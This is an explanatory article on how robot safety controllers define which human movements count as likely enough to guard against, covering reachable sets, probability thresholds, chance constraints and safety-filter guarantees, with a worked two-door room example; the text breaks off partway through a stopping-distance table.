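# Defining "Likely" Human Behaviour for Safe Robot Control When Human Intent Cannot Be Observed

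## A robot that must avoid people whose intentions it cannot see

Safe robot control is the branch of robotics that tries to guarantee, usually by mathematical analysis, that a robot avoids states its designers have ruled out, such as a collision. Avoiding walls and furniture requires a map and a model of how the robot moves, and avoiding people also requires an assumption about what they will do next. If that assumption is too broad, the robot can hardly move, and if it is too narrow, the guarantee fails as soon as someone does something the designers left out. Many methods therefore guard only against human actions that count as likely enough, but what is likely depends on what the person wants to do, which the robot cannot measure directly.

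Suppose a person is walking up the middle of a room 6 m wide at 1 m/s. The far wall is 4 m ahead of them and has two doors, 3 m apart. A wheeled robot is half a metre from the left-hand wall, 2 m further up the room than the person, and has to cross to the right-hand side. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) explains its method using almost the same scene, with a ground robot, one person and two possible goals.

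### State, action and the safety constraint

The state, x, is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one instant. Two floor coordinates may be enough for the person, though some models add velocity. The robot's state includes its heading, because a wheeled machine cannot slide sideways. The action, u, is what each party chooses at that instant. In the model of Bansal and colleagues, the person chooses a walking direction and the robot chooses a speed and a turning rate. *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, by Koschi, Pek and colleagues, instead treats the pedestrian's action as an acceleration, which rules out instant changes of direction.

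The dynamics, ẋ = f(x, u), give the rate ẋ at which the state x changes under action u. For a person walking at speed v in direction θ, one position coordinate changes at rate v cos θ and the other at v sin θ. The dynamics do not explain why the person chose θ.

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* (Hu, Siu and Chen, 2026) requires that the patch of floor under an indoor wheeled robot never overlap the patch under any person before the robot reaches its goal. This is much harder than checking for contact now, because an action that breaks no constraint when taken can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) makes this point with the example of a car that accelerates towards stopped traffic. The robot therefore has to look ahead at least as far as the time it needs to stop.

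A person can walk into a parked robot, and no control method prevents that. In *Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments*, Liu, Roehm and colleagues (2017) therefore aim for passive safety, meaning the robot must have stopped before any contact. Before each motion command goes to the wheels, their software checks whether the robot could carry it out and then brake to a halt without entering any place a pedestrian could have reached by then. If the check fails, the robot continues the last manoeuvre that passed, which ends in a stop.

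### The worst-case disc

The most cautious assumption is that a person may take any physically possible action at any instant, including whichever is worst for the robot. Roboticists call this the worst-case human. Hu and colleagues model it as a pursuit game, with the person as pursuer and the robot as evader. The assumption is useful, though unrealistic, because a robot that is safe against a pursuer is also safe against anyone less determined with the same physical limits.

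The forward reachable set contains every state the person could be in at time t, given every state they might be in now and every sequence of actions open to them. For someone who can walk in any direction at up to 1 m/s, the set after t seconds is a disc of radius t metres around their starting point. They reach the edge by walking straight at full speed, and any point inside by walking more slowly or less directly. Its area grows with the square of the time, from 3.1 square metres after one second to 12.6 after two and 28.3 after three, when the disc is 6 m across and touches both side walls of the room.

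That figure is low because it is calculated for a point moving at only 1 m/s. With the body diameter of 0.54 m that Liu and colleagues assume, the area at three seconds rises to about 34 square metres, before allowing for the robot's own width. Both Liu and colleagues and Koschi and colleagues cap the person's speed at 2 m/s, roughly where walking turns into running. At that speed, the three-second disc covers 113 square metres.

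Suppose the robot crosses the room in a straight line at 1 m/s. Even if both the robot and the person are treated as points, the growing disc reaches the robot after just over two seconds, before the robot is halfway across. If the robot stays where it is, the disc reaches it after 3.2 seconds. The robot has no complete path across the room that the person could not possibly block.

A robot that only has to be at rest before contact has an easier task, because it needs to predict only as far ahead as it takes to brake. It can then measure again and draw a new, small disc. With one person in the room, it would probably wait and then pass behind them. In a crowd, it can't do this because the discs merge. Liu and colleagues simulated a robot travelling in the same direction as a dense stream of pedestrians. The robot took 96 seconds to cover 23 m with a fixed safety field, which assumed that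 anyone might approach at full speed at any moment, and 26 seconds with reachable sets that accounted for each pedestrian's current velocity. Against the stream, both versions moved slowly, at 0.10 and 0.15 m/s.

The velocity-based sets are smaller because walkers cannot change their motion instantly. If nobody accelerates or brakes harder than 0.6 m/s², the limit in both pedestrian models, a person walking at 1 m/s will be within 0.3 m of a point 1 m straight ahead after one second. The full-speed assumption gives a disc 2 m in radius. After three seconds, the two radii are 2.7 m and 6 m. The acceleration limit therefore helps a lot over the time it takes to brake, but less over the time it takes to cross a room.

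These limits are also not strictly physical, since people can exceed them. When Liu and colleagues compared their limits with recorded walking on a street in Zurich, people stayed inside the predicted sets in 98.8% of about 20,000 test cases. Nearly all the other cases involved people moving faster than 2 m/s. The "worst case" therefore excluded some real pedestrians, and the designers could have included them only by making every set larger.

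### Ignoring some of what a person could do

As the set of positions a person might reach grows, the robot soon has nowhere to go. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* describes the "freezing robot problem", in which the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe and the robot stops. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) notes that robots become overcautious at crowd densities well below that point. Even one person can cause delays, and *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) gives the case of a pedestrian on a zebra crossing whose overestimated reachable set holds up two automated vehicles. A safety filter is a component that overrides the robot's intended action when it could lead to an unavoidable failure. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu (2026) simulated encounters between a car and a person crossing the road, and found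 that a filter that assumed any action was always possible completed 37.6% of its tasks, while one that used its observations to narrow the possibilities completed 99.8%.

To narrow the range of human actions the robot must guard against, designers choose an allowed action set, which contains the actions considered at a given moment. The robot ignores all others. Bajcsy and Fisac describe sets ranging from every action the person could take to a much smaller set that excludes, for instance, reckless behaviour by someone aware of the danger.

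In the room with two doors, a designer might allow any speed up to 1 m/s but only directions within 45 degrees of straight ahead, which takes in both doors. The area the person could reach in three seconds shrinks from a full disc to a quarter of one, about 7 square metres, all in front of them, so the robot can pass behind them. But people do sometimes turn back, for example to get a forgotten bag. Turning back is outside the allowed action set, so the guarantee, which covers only people who stay within that set, would no longer apply. The robot might still avoid the person, but the analysis doesn't ensure that it will.

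### Three things that can be likely

A designer who wants to keep only a person's likely actions and drop the rest has to decide which probability "likely" refers to. The model used by Bansal and colleagues contains three: the probability of an action now, given the person's position and intent (here, the door they are heading for); the probability that the person will be at a certain position some seconds later; and the probability of each possible intent. The robot's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible intents. These three kinds of probability are easy to confuse, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same piece of floor.

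A cutoff on unlikely actions can exclude a movement that a cutoff on unlikely intents would keep. Suppose a robot assigns a 5% probability to a person wanting the right-hand door and 95% to their wanting the other. The probability of a sharp step to the right is 0.4 if they want the right-hand door and 0.01 if they want the other, so its overall probability is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95, or about 3%. If the designer ignores actions below 5%, the robot will not be prepared for the step. Ignoring only intents below 1% would keep the right-hand door under consideration, and the robot would be prepared.

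A series of ordinary actions can take a person to a very unlikely position. If each of ten successive moves has a probability of 0.3 and the moves are independent, the whole sequence has a probability of about six in a million, and so does any position the person can reach only by that sequence. A robot that tests each action separately will allow for the person reaching that position, but a robot that tests only the final position probably will not.

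A robot has to give some weight to a person's less likely intents, and its designer decides how much. For automated cars, Koschi and colleagues reject the simplest policy, planning for the most likely intent alone, because a pedestrian who will most likely wait at the kerb may still step out at the last second, when it could be too late to avoid a fatal collision.

### What the sensors leave out

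Better sensors would not solve the problem, because cameras and laser scanners do not measure intent, and the robot has to infer it from behaviour. In their experiments with a real robot, Bansal and colleagues tracked the person's position 200 times a second with motion-capture cameras, about as good a view as any robot will get. Measurements outside the laboratory are rougher. In the recordings from a moving vehicle that Koschi and colleagues used, the uncertainty reached 0.96 m in position and 1.5 m/s in speed. A designer who can bound such errors can allow for them by starting the reachable set from a larger patch of floor, but that does not correct an error about which door the person wants.

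Behaviour often fits more than one intent. From 4 m away, the directions to the two doors differ by 41 degrees, and a person walking straight up the middle is equally far from both. At 1 m from the wall, the directions differ by 113 degrees and the intended door is clear, but by then the robot has lost most of the time it had to react. The person may also want neither door. In one test by Bansal and colleagues, the participant walked straight between the two goals in the robot's model.

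Hu includes a person's willingness to cooperate, as well as their destination, among the hidden facts that matter. In the room, someone who has noticed the robot and means to give way would differ in this respect from someone who has not looked up from their phone, but the two might walk identically for several steps.

Finer details of movement carry some information about intent. In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) found that observers could detect intention in simple movements by relying on a few features, and did better when those features were more pronounced. But in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, participants who watched from a natural viewpoint as people reached for an object could not reliably tell whether those people meant to drink from it or move it. Both results suggest that a movement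 can give some evidence of intent without establishing it, though they concern hand movements rather than walking and so apply to the two doors only by analogy.

Sometimes a person has not yet settled on an intent that a robot could detect. In *Body dynamics of gait affect value-based decisions*, Grießbach, Incagli and colleagues (2021) asked people to walk up to an obstacle and pass it on the left or right to collect points. When the points appeared before they set off, participants chose the side with more points 99.9% of the time. In a second experiment, the points appeared only one step before the turning zone, about half a second ahead, and the choice depended partly on which foot was landing. Participants tended to avoid the turn that required crossing one leg over the other, even when that meant collecting fewer points. When both sides offered equal points, the odds of their taking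 the easier turn were nearly four to one. *Embodied decisions during walking* (Grießbach, Raßbach and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up in a room 5.9 m long, found that people also favoured whichever target needed the smaller turn.

These studies show that a walker can make the choice within half a second of turning. They don't show how often people cross a real room undecided, because the experimenters deliberately withheld the information. Liu and colleagues tested their pedestrian predictions over 1.6 seconds, and a robot that predicts that far ahead may be predicting a decision the person has not yet made.

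## Ways to define which human actions are likely enough

A robot that cannot tell which door a person wants to use can still estimate the probability of each possible next move. Its designer must then choose a probability cut-off for what counts as likely enough. Roboticists have applied such cut-offs to the person's future position, the risk of a collision and the person's next action.

The worst-case assumption sets no cut-off for likelihood, and it can work over short times. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017) describes Volvo's City Safety system, which works out everywhere the car could be within the next half second and checks for objects there. The system does this in city driving, below 35 mph. At high speed, the set of positions the car could reach becomes so large that the system would intervene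 far too often.

### Likely positions

Bansal and colleagues begin with the places where a person might end up. For each intent g, their model has a probability P(u | x, g) that a person at x takes action u. Applying this step by step, together with the dynamics, gives the probability of each later position if the person wants g. The robot then weights the results by its belief b(g) to get an overall probability for position x after τ seconds:

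P(x, τ) = Σ b(g) P(x, τ | g), summed over the intents

The ε-likely states are the positions whose probability exceeds a threshold ε, and the robot plans a path that avoids them:

K_ε(τ) = {x : P(x, τ) > ε}

Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, notes that a strict notion of safety would require ε = 0. If the model gives every action a nonzero probability, setting ε = 0 brings back the full reachable set.

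The ε-likely states depend heavily on the robot's starting belief. Suppose a person has a 4% chance of being on a patch of floor near the right-hand door if they want that door, and no chance if they want the other. If the robot considers both doors equally likely, the overall probability is 2%, and a robot with ε at 1% avoids the patch. If the robot gives the right-hand door only a 20% chance, the probability falls to 0.8% and the robot ignores the patch. A mistaken belief can therefore make the robot ignore the places the person is heading for.

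The size of the grid cells matters too. Suppose the person's position in two seconds is spread evenly over 4 square metres. Each cell has a probability of 6.25% on a grid of half-metre cells, but only 0.25% on a grid of 10 cm cells. With the threshold ε at 1%, the robot avoids the whole area on the coarse grid and ignores all of it on the fine one. For her comparisons, Bajcsy avoids this problem by choosing ε so that the states the robot keeps hold a stated share of the total probability.

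### Likely collisions

A designer may care less about where the person goes than about whether the robot hits them. A chance constraint is a requirement that the probability of a collision stay below a stated number. de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision*, apply it to the robot's whole plan. If η is the largest acceptable probability, the constraint is:

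P(the robot keeps its distance from every person at every step of the plan) ≥ 1 − η

Under this definition, the designer cannot write down an allowed action set in advance, because the robot ignores whichever human actions would make its chosen plan fail, and those depend on the plan. For example, a robot that passes behind the person accepts the small chance that they turn back, while one that passes in front accepts the small chance that they speed up.

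Most earlier planners applied the limit to each step separately, which makes the risk of the whole plan hard to judge. If a plan has 20 steps with a 1% collision probability at each, the sum of 20% is an upper bound on the plan's risk, and treating the steps as independent gives 18%. But the steps are not independent, because a person who is in the robot's way at one instant is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If the same few futures account for the risk at every step, the risk of the whole plan is only 1%. Checking the same motion at 40 instants instead of 20 raises the sum to 40% without making the robot more dangerous. De Groot and colleagues point out that such overestimates can leave the planner with no acceptable path, so that the robot freezes.

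Bajcsy's planner approximates a plan's collision probability by the largest probability at any single step. The true probability can't be lower than this, so the approximation errs towards optimism, though she notes that frequent replanning makes up for some of the error. De Groot and colleagues instead sample possible futures for everyone near the robot and look for a plan that avoids collisions in all of them, choosing the number of samples based on the risk they are willing to accept. Their limit also covers all the people together, whereas separate 1% limits for ten people could allow a chance of hitting someone close to 10%.

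The guarantee holds only for the predicted distribution, as de Groot and colleagues state. If the prediction leaves out where a person is actually going, the actual risk may be far higher than a calculated risk of 1%.

### Likely actions

The definition that Bansal and colleagues adopt for their own robot applies the threshold to what the person does at each instant. The robot first averages the action probabilities over the possible intents, weighted by its belief:

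P(u | x, b) = Σ b(g) P(u | x, g)

The δ-likely actions are those for which this value is at least δ, and they make up the allowed action set:

U_δ(x, b) = {u : P(u | x, b) ≥ δ}

The robot then treats all allowed actions as equally possible. An action that barely passes the threshold enlarges the predicted set as much as the most likely action would.

Because the allowed action set depends on the belief, it changes as the robot watches the person. After seeing action u, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

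b⁺(g) = b(g) P(u | x, g) / P(u | x, b)

A prediction several steps ahead therefore has to include what the robot would believe by then. Bajcsy explains that using the present belief throughout is a mistake because it amounts to assuming that the person chooses an intent again at every step, so their second step need not be consistent with their first.

To avoid this, Bansal and colleagues combine the person's position and the robot's belief in one joint state, z = (x, b). It changes at the rate:

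ż = (f(x, u), γ(b⁺ − b) + k(b))

The first part describes the person's ordinary motion. In the second, γ is how often the robot observes the person, and k(b) accounts for changes in the person's intent, so it is zero if that intent is fixed. In Bajcsy's version for people who may switch goals, k(b) pulls the belief back towards a fixed distribution over the goals, so older evidence counts for less over time.

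The robot can now compute every joint state that the person could bring about using allowed actions only:

R_δ(τ) = {z : some sequence of actions, each in U_δ at the moment the person takes it, leads to z after τ seconds}

Dropping the belief from each of these joint states leaves a set of floor positions, K̃_δ(τ), which the robot plans around.

To find R_δ, Bansal and colleagues use a function V(τ, z) that is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside. At the start, the set is a small region around the current state. It then grows according to a Hamilton-Jacobi equation:

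∂V/∂τ + max ∇V · f(z, u) = 0, with the maximum over u in U_δ(z)

Here f(z, u) is the rate of change of the joint state. The maximum moves the set's boundary outwards as fast as any allowed action can. A worst-case analysis uses the same equation but takes the maximum over every possible action, regardless of the belief.

Bajcsy reports that the computation grows exponentially with the number of intents but only linearly with how far ahead the robot looks. Two doors need a three-dimensional grid, with two dimensions for the floor and one for the belief, while ten doors would need eleven dimensions. When people can change their minds, the full position probabilities become harder to compute as the robot looks further ahead, because the predictor has to follow every possible sequence of goals. Two goals over 11 steps, or 1.8 seconds, give 2,048 sequences, and Bajcsy found predictions further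 ahead too slow to compute.

### Two doors and two thresholds

Suppose the person in the room with two doors has walked up the middle and is now 1.5 m from the far wall. The doors are 3 m apart, so one is 45° to the person's left and the other 45° to the right. The robot's belief is 0.8 for the left door and 0.2 for the right.

Bansal and colleagues model a walker's heading as a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the direction of the goal, with a standard deviation σ of π/4 radians, or 45°. Heading is a continuous quantity, so the curve gives a probability density and not a probability. For heading θ and a door in direction μ, the density per radian is:

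p(θ) = 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−(θ − μ)² / 2σ²)

The density peaks at 0.51 when the person walks directly towards the door. It falls to 0.31 at one standard deviation from that heading and to 0.07 at two. Weighting the densities for the two doors by 0.8 and 0.2 gives the last column below.

| Heading | Density if they want the left door | Density if they want the right door | Density given the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
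| 45° left | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Straight ahead | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 45° right | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

The robot excludes the heading that leads directly to the right-hand door when δ is 0.2, but keeps it when δ is 0.1. The allowed action set runs from 29° right to 99° left when δ is 0.2, and from 71° right to 120° left when δ is 0.1. Both thresholds allow walking straight ahead, which has a density of 0.31. That density doesn't depend on the robot's belief about the doors, because straight ahead is equally far from both directions.

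The prediction for the next step uses the updated belief. Suppose the steps are short enough for the doors to stay at about 45°. If the person steps directly towards the left-hand door, belief in that door rises from 0.80 to 0.97. This lowers the density of a turn to the right-hand door from 0.16 to 0.08, so a robot with δ at 0.1 stops allowing for that turn.

An excluded action can also become likely enough again as the robot updates its belief. With δ at 0.2, the robot allows for the person veering up to 29° right on the first step. If they veer that far, the belief that they are heading for the right-hand door rises from 0.20 to 0.48, and the density of heading directly for it rises to 0.28, which is above the threshold. The robot therefore still allows for the person reaching the right-hand door under the higher threshold, but only by turning gradually. Someone who turns sharply will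 get there sooner than the robot has allowed for.

### From unlikely actions to unlikely positions

A robot that removes unlikely actions does not calculate how likely each position is, but it removes many of the same positions as a robot that does. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the effect in the earlier ten-move example, where a series of moderately likely actions led to a very unlikely position.

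To reach the outermost positions on one side, a person must hold an extreme heading nearly all the way. If the robot drops that heading, those positions disappear from the predicted set. Positions nearer the middle remain, because many combinations of steps lead to them.

The match is loose, and the prediction usually includes too many places. With δ at 0.1 in the room, it includes places that the person could reach only by walking 120° left at every step for as long as the belief allows it, although such a path has almost no probability under the model. In Bajcsy's simulations with δ at 0.02, the predicted positions filled about 45% of the full reachable set, roughly twice the share filled by the ε-likely states. Raising δ brings the two sets closer, but Bansal and colleagues warn that too high a threshold makes the prediction overly optimistic.

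The surplus is useful when the model is misspecified, meaning that it leaves out the person's true intent or way of choosing. Suppose the person wants neither door and is walking to a noticeboard between them. Under the model, each step is a 45° miss of one door or the other. If the misses are independent, ten in a row are less than 1% as likely as ten steps straight at a door, so the probabilities of the positions the person is heading for may fall below ε. A robot that thresholds single actions still includes the straight path in its predictions, because each step is likely enough on its own. When the participant in Bansal and colleagues' test walked between the two modelled goals, the robot passed safely.

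### When the starting belief is wrong

Bansal and colleagues also give a condition under which the prediction is safe even though the belief is wrong. Let g* be the person's true intent. For every action u, the following must hold:

if P(u | x, g*) ≥ δ, then P(u | x, b) ≥ δ

The robot does not need to know the true probabilities, but its estimates must put every truly likely action on the likely side of the threshold. K̃_δ then contains every position the person can reach through those actions. Because the robot's belief changes as the person moves, this condition must hold at every step for the argument to cover a whole path.

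In the noticeboard case, the condition holds at the start. Suppose the robot gives each door a probability of 0.5, δ is 0.1, and people walking to the noticeboard vary in heading as much as people walking to a door. Likely headings toward the noticeboard then extend 81° to each side of straight ahead, which is within the robot's allowed action set of 107° to each side.

The condition fails in a case that looks easier. If the belief is again 0.8 and 0.2 and the person really wants the right-hand door, their likely headings run from 126° right to 36° left, but the allowed action set stops at 71° right. About a quarter of their steps would fall between 71° and 126° right, outside the set. These steps go sideways or partly backwards, so they matter most to a robot passing behind the person.

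More evidence for the right-hand door would narrow this gap but not close it. At the outer edge of the person's likely headings, the density is exactly δ for the right-hand door and lower for the left-hand door, so any weighted average of the two is below δ. With Gaussian headings like these, the condition holds only if the robot is certain of the right-hand door.

A lower threshold fixes this. The averaged density of an action is at least b(g*) × P(u | x, g*), the robot's belief in the true intent times the action's true density. If the robot must cover every action with a true density of at least 0.1, and its belief in the true intent is at least 0.2, it can set its threshold at 0.02. The designer must then be sure that this belief never falls below 0.2, which is hard to guarantee because the robot cannot observe the intent.

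### Density, units and total probability

A density threshold has units. In the example, δ = 0.2 means 0.2 per radian, or 0.0035 per degree. If a programmer measured headings in degrees and left δ at 0.2, no heading would pass, because even the most likely heading has a density of only 0.007 per degree. The allowed action set would be empty and the robot would guard against nothing. If the programmer measured in full turns, the heading towards the right-hand door would have a density of 0.98 and would pass. Sorting the headings into bins doesn't help much, since halving the width of the bins roughly halves the probability of each.

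A threshold on total probability avoids the problem with units, because a share of the probability is the same in radians, degrees or turns. *Tree based credible set estimation* (Lee and Nicholls, 2020) defines a highest-density set as all the points above a density cut-off, chosen so that the set holds a stated share of the probability. A robot could add headings to the set, densest first, until it held, say, 90%. In the two-door example, the set for δ = 0.2 holds about 74% of the probability and the set for δ = 0.1 holds about 90%. The direct heading to the right-hand door joins the set when its share reaches about 82%.

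The shares also make the choice of δ easier to judge. A designer might accept δ = 0.2 without much thought, but would probably hesitate over a robot that ignores a quarter of the steps its model predicts.

Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, use total probability to predict a human-driven car. Their predictor gives a Gaussian for the steering rate and another for the acceleration, and for each they keep the interval around the mean that holds a share γ of the probability:

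u_i ∈ [μ_i − w, μ_i + w], with w chosen so that the interval holds γ

This γ is a share of probability, unlike the γ in the joint dynamics, which is an observation rate. When the driver does something the predictor considered unlikely, the robot lowers a confidence value β, which widens the Gaussian by a factor of 1/√β. If β falls from 1 to 0.25, the intervals double in width although γ stays the same. Because the method trims steering and acceleration separately, two 90% intervals together cover only 81% of the joint probability if the two quantities are independent.

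Selecting actions by total probability still depends on how the designer describes them. *On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions* (2021) notes that a highest-density region can change when the same quantity is expressed in a different variable. Suppose the designer describes each forward step by its sideways speed instead of its heading. For a person walking at 1 m/s, a step 45° to the right then has a density of 0.22 per m/s, while a step straight ahead stays at 0.31. Sideways steps are now denser relative to straight ones, so the densest 90% no longer contains the same steps.

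An action set that contains 90% of single steps can contain a much smaller share of whole paths. If each of ten independent steps has a 90% chance of being in the allowed set, all ten are in it only about 35% of the time. Many of the other paths still end inside the predicted area, because later steps can make up for one outside the set, but the designer can't work out how many from the 90% figure alone.

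Driggs-Campbell and colleagues apply the threshold to whole paths. They find the smallest area that contains a share α of the recorded driving paths and treat the rest as outliers. They do this separately for each type of situation, such as an attentive or a distracted driver, because their method assumes that the paths within each group form a single cluster. If one group included the paths to both doors, the area would also cover the space between the doors.

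They suggest watching how the area shrinks as they reject more paths. If a few paths lie far from the others, the area shrinks quickly at first and then levels off, which gives a natural stopping point. If the paths are evenly spread, each rejection shrinks the area by about the same amount, so there is no clear stopping point. People took the rejected paths, so a designer who discards one in ten should look at what those people were doing.

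Shih (2019), in *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior*, ranks a person's possible control inputs and keeps the k most likely. The robot allows for everything between the lowest and the highest of these, so if the two most likely inputs are a left turn and a right turn, it also allows for going straight. Widening the range in stages produces a series of nested sets. Shih measures each set's coverage afterwards by counting how many recorded trajectories stay entirely inside it. In tests with eight participants, the sets captured from 75% to 100% of the trajectories.

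### The definitions compared

Some designers set no threshold on actions. Hu keeps every action that belongs to a sufficiently probable intent. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) replaces the human reachable set with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to size a prediction region so that it contains the true outcome at a stated rate. Others, including Koschi and colleagues, start from fixed limits on how fast people move.

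| Definition | What the robot guards against | What the designer chooses | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible action | Everything the person could physically do | How far ahead to look | The set soon fills the room |
| ε-likely states | Positions with a probability above ε | ε and the size of the grid cells | Depends heavily on the starting belief |
| Chance constraint | Enough possible futures to keep the collision risk of the plan below η | η | Holds only for the predicted distribution |
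| δ-likely actions | Any sequence of actions that each have a density of at least δ | δ and the units of the action | A sharp turn towards a less favoured goal may fall outside |
| Total probability of actions | A range of actions holding a share γ of the probability at each step | γ and how to describe the action | A share of steps is not a share of paths |
| Share of recorded paths | The smallest area containing a share α of past trajectories | α and how to group the recordings | Discards things people really did |
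| Most likely actions by rank | The range spanned by the k likeliest actions | k and the list of actions | The designer has to measure the coverage afterwards |
| Belief threshold | Every action belonging to an intent whose probability is high enough | The lowest probability an intent may have | The robot may drop the true intent |
| Calibrated error radius | A region around the predicted position, sized from past errors | How often the region must contain the person | New situations may differ from past ones |
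| Fixed physical limits | Every movement within stated limits, such as 2 m/s | The limits | Some people exceed them |

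## What a safety guarantee proves, and how a wrong threshold breaks it

After choosing an allowed action set, a designer works out where the robot can stay safe even if the person always takes the worst action in that set. Roboticists treat this as a pursuit game like the one Hu and colleagues used for the worst-case human, but the robot's imagined opponent can take only allowed actions.

### The value of the game

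The game needs a score. Bajcsy and Fisac use a safety margin ℓ(x), which is negative when the state x is a failure. For a robot and a pedestrian, ℓ could be the gap between them in metres. The score of a whole encounter is the smallest margin at any time during it, and the value function V gives that score when both sides play as well as they can:

V(x) = max over robot strategies, min over the person's strategies, of the smallest ℓ(x_t) for t ≥ 0

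The safe set contains every state where V is zero or more. Where V is negative, the opponent can force a failure whatever the robot does, even if the two are still several metres apart. (This V is a different function from the one that traced the forward reachable set, which was negative inside the set.)

Comparing every possible strategy would take far too long. The Isaacs equation, named after the mathematician Rufus Isaacs, breaks the game into single rounds. If u_R is the robot's action, u_H the person's, U_H(x) the allowed action set and x⁺ the state one round later, then:

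V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u_R of min over u_H in U_H(x) of V(x⁺) }

The equation is easiest to read from the inside out. V(x⁺) is the smallest margin still to come after this round. The inner minimum picks the allowed human action that makes this margin smallest. The person chooses after the robot, so the robot cannot rely on surprising them. The maximum picks the robot action with the best worst case. The outer minimum takes the smaller of that result and the present margin, because keeping its distance later does not undo the robot touching someone now.

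Suppose a robot and a person face each other on a row of floor tiles, with three empty tiles between them. The robot is moving at two tiles per round and can reduce that speed by one each round. The person may step forward one tile per round, and only contact with a moving robot counts as failure. If the robot slows to one tile per round and the person steps forward, one empty tile remains. The robot stops in the next round, so V is 1. If the robot instead keeps its speed for one more round, no empty tiles remain, and it hits the person on its next move even if it brakes. The maximum in the equation therefore selects braking now.

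*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) solves the equation for a fixed number of steps by setting V equal to ℓ at the last step and working backwards. For problems too large to solve on a grid, *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) trains one neural network to keep the margin high and another to lower it, and estimates V by repeatedly running them against each other.

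The game is less pessimistic than the growing disc around the person in the room with two doors, because the robot can respond as the person moves. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, give this as a reason to prefer the game to planning around a forward reachable set. But they find that the game still often marks safe states as unsafe when it allows for any physically possible action by the person.

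### The safety filter theorem

A robot that only played this game would be safe but not much use, because it would only try to keep away from people. A safety filter therefore leaves the task to an ordinary planner. The filter that Bajcsy and Fisac describe has three parts. A fallback policy tries only to avoid failure, for example by braking. A monitor checks whether the fallback could still avoid failure after the planner's proposed action. If not, an intervention rule replaces that action with one that passes the check, such as the fallback's action.

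Their theorem starts from a state that the monitor judges safe under the fallback policy. From there, with any planner at all:

if u_H is in U_H(x) at every step, then the robot never enters the failure set

If the fallback works from the current state, the robot has at least one acceptable action, which is to use the fallback. If the robot takes the planner's action because it passed the check, the fallback will still work from the next state, whichever allowed action the person takes. The same argument applies at each later step for as long as the person takes only allowed actions.

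The guarantee therefore holds even if the planner is badly designed or is a neural network that nobody fully understands. The fallback can also be poor, provided the monitor correctly predicts when it will work. A poor fallback works from fewer states, so the filter has to intervene more often. The braking check that Liu and colleagues ran before each motion command follows the same pattern.

The condition on the person is much harder to meet, because it covers every action they take. If they take one action outside the allowed action set, the theorem no longer applies to what follows, so it does not give a probability of failure or even show that failure is unlikely. Suppose a person has a one in a thousand chance of taking an excluded action in any given second, independently of every other second. The condition then holds throughout a ten-second encounter about 99% of the time, but throughout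 an hour of encounters only about 3% of the time. Most of the excluded actions would do no harm, but the designer cannot use the theorem to identify which ones.

As with the δ-likely actions, probability matters only in deciding what goes into the set. Bajcsy and Fisac describe the opponent as a worst-case model rather than a statistically calibrated one.

Bajcsy and Fisac note that, under a hard guarantee of this kind, a failure can only come from a violated assumption. After an accident, investigators can therefore check the assumptions, which include the allowed action set, the model of how the robot and person move, and the robot's information about where they are. When a neural network estimates V, an error in the estimate may also make the robot fail, even if the person's actions stayed within the allowed set. Bajcsy and Fisac expect systems built on learned models to offer only statistical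 assurances for the foreseeable future.

### A larger allowed set means a smaller safe set

Suppose the designer lowers the likelihood threshold, which adds actions to the allowed set without removing any. The Isaacs equation now takes the minimum over the imagined person's old actions and the new ones, so V cannot rise in any state. Every unsafe state stays unsafe, and some safe states may become unsafe. In the tile example, V falls from 1 to 0 if the person may step two tiles per round, and to −1 if they may step three. The safe set stays the same only if the new actions give the person no useful advantage, for example if they all lead away from the robot.

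Raising the threshold is tempting because the calculated safe set grows and the robot gets more done, although people are no more predictable than before.

Tian and colleagues adjust the allowed action set while the robot is running. In one example, an automated car merges into a roundabout near a human driver, who may either make room or expect the car to wait. The car infers which role the driver has taken and how well the driver fits the model. It then discards the driver's possible future manoeuvres with probability at or below a threshold ε. The lowest and highest control inputs in the remaining manoeuvres become the limits on the opponent in the game. If the driver's behaviour fits neither role, the model spreads its probability over all the manoeuvres, the limits widen, and the car goes back to guarding against everything.

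Nakamura and Bansal test this widening in a simulated junction where a human driver makes a U-turn that the robot car's predictor did not predict. With a fixed level of trust in the predictor, the car detects the U-turn too late and crashes. When it widens its predictions as the driver departs from them, it detects the danger two seconds earlier and stops before the stop line. But the car can widen its predictions only after it has observed unexpected behaviour, so this gives little protection against a sudden movement at close range.

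### Stopping for a walker and for a runner

The cost of leaving out an action is easiest to see when a robot has to stop. Suppose a robot is travelling at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.2 s to react and then brakes at 1.5 m/s². It covers 0.3 m before it starts braking and 0.75 m while braking, so it stops after 1.05 m and 1.2 s. Meanwhile, a person may be coming straight towards it. If v is the robot's speed, t its reaction time, a its braking rate and w the person's highest allowed speed, the robot can stop before contact only if they start at least this far apart:

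D = vt + v²/2a + w(t + v/a)

| Highest speed allowed for the person | Distance the person covers in 1.2 s | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s (standing still) | 0 m | 1.05 m |
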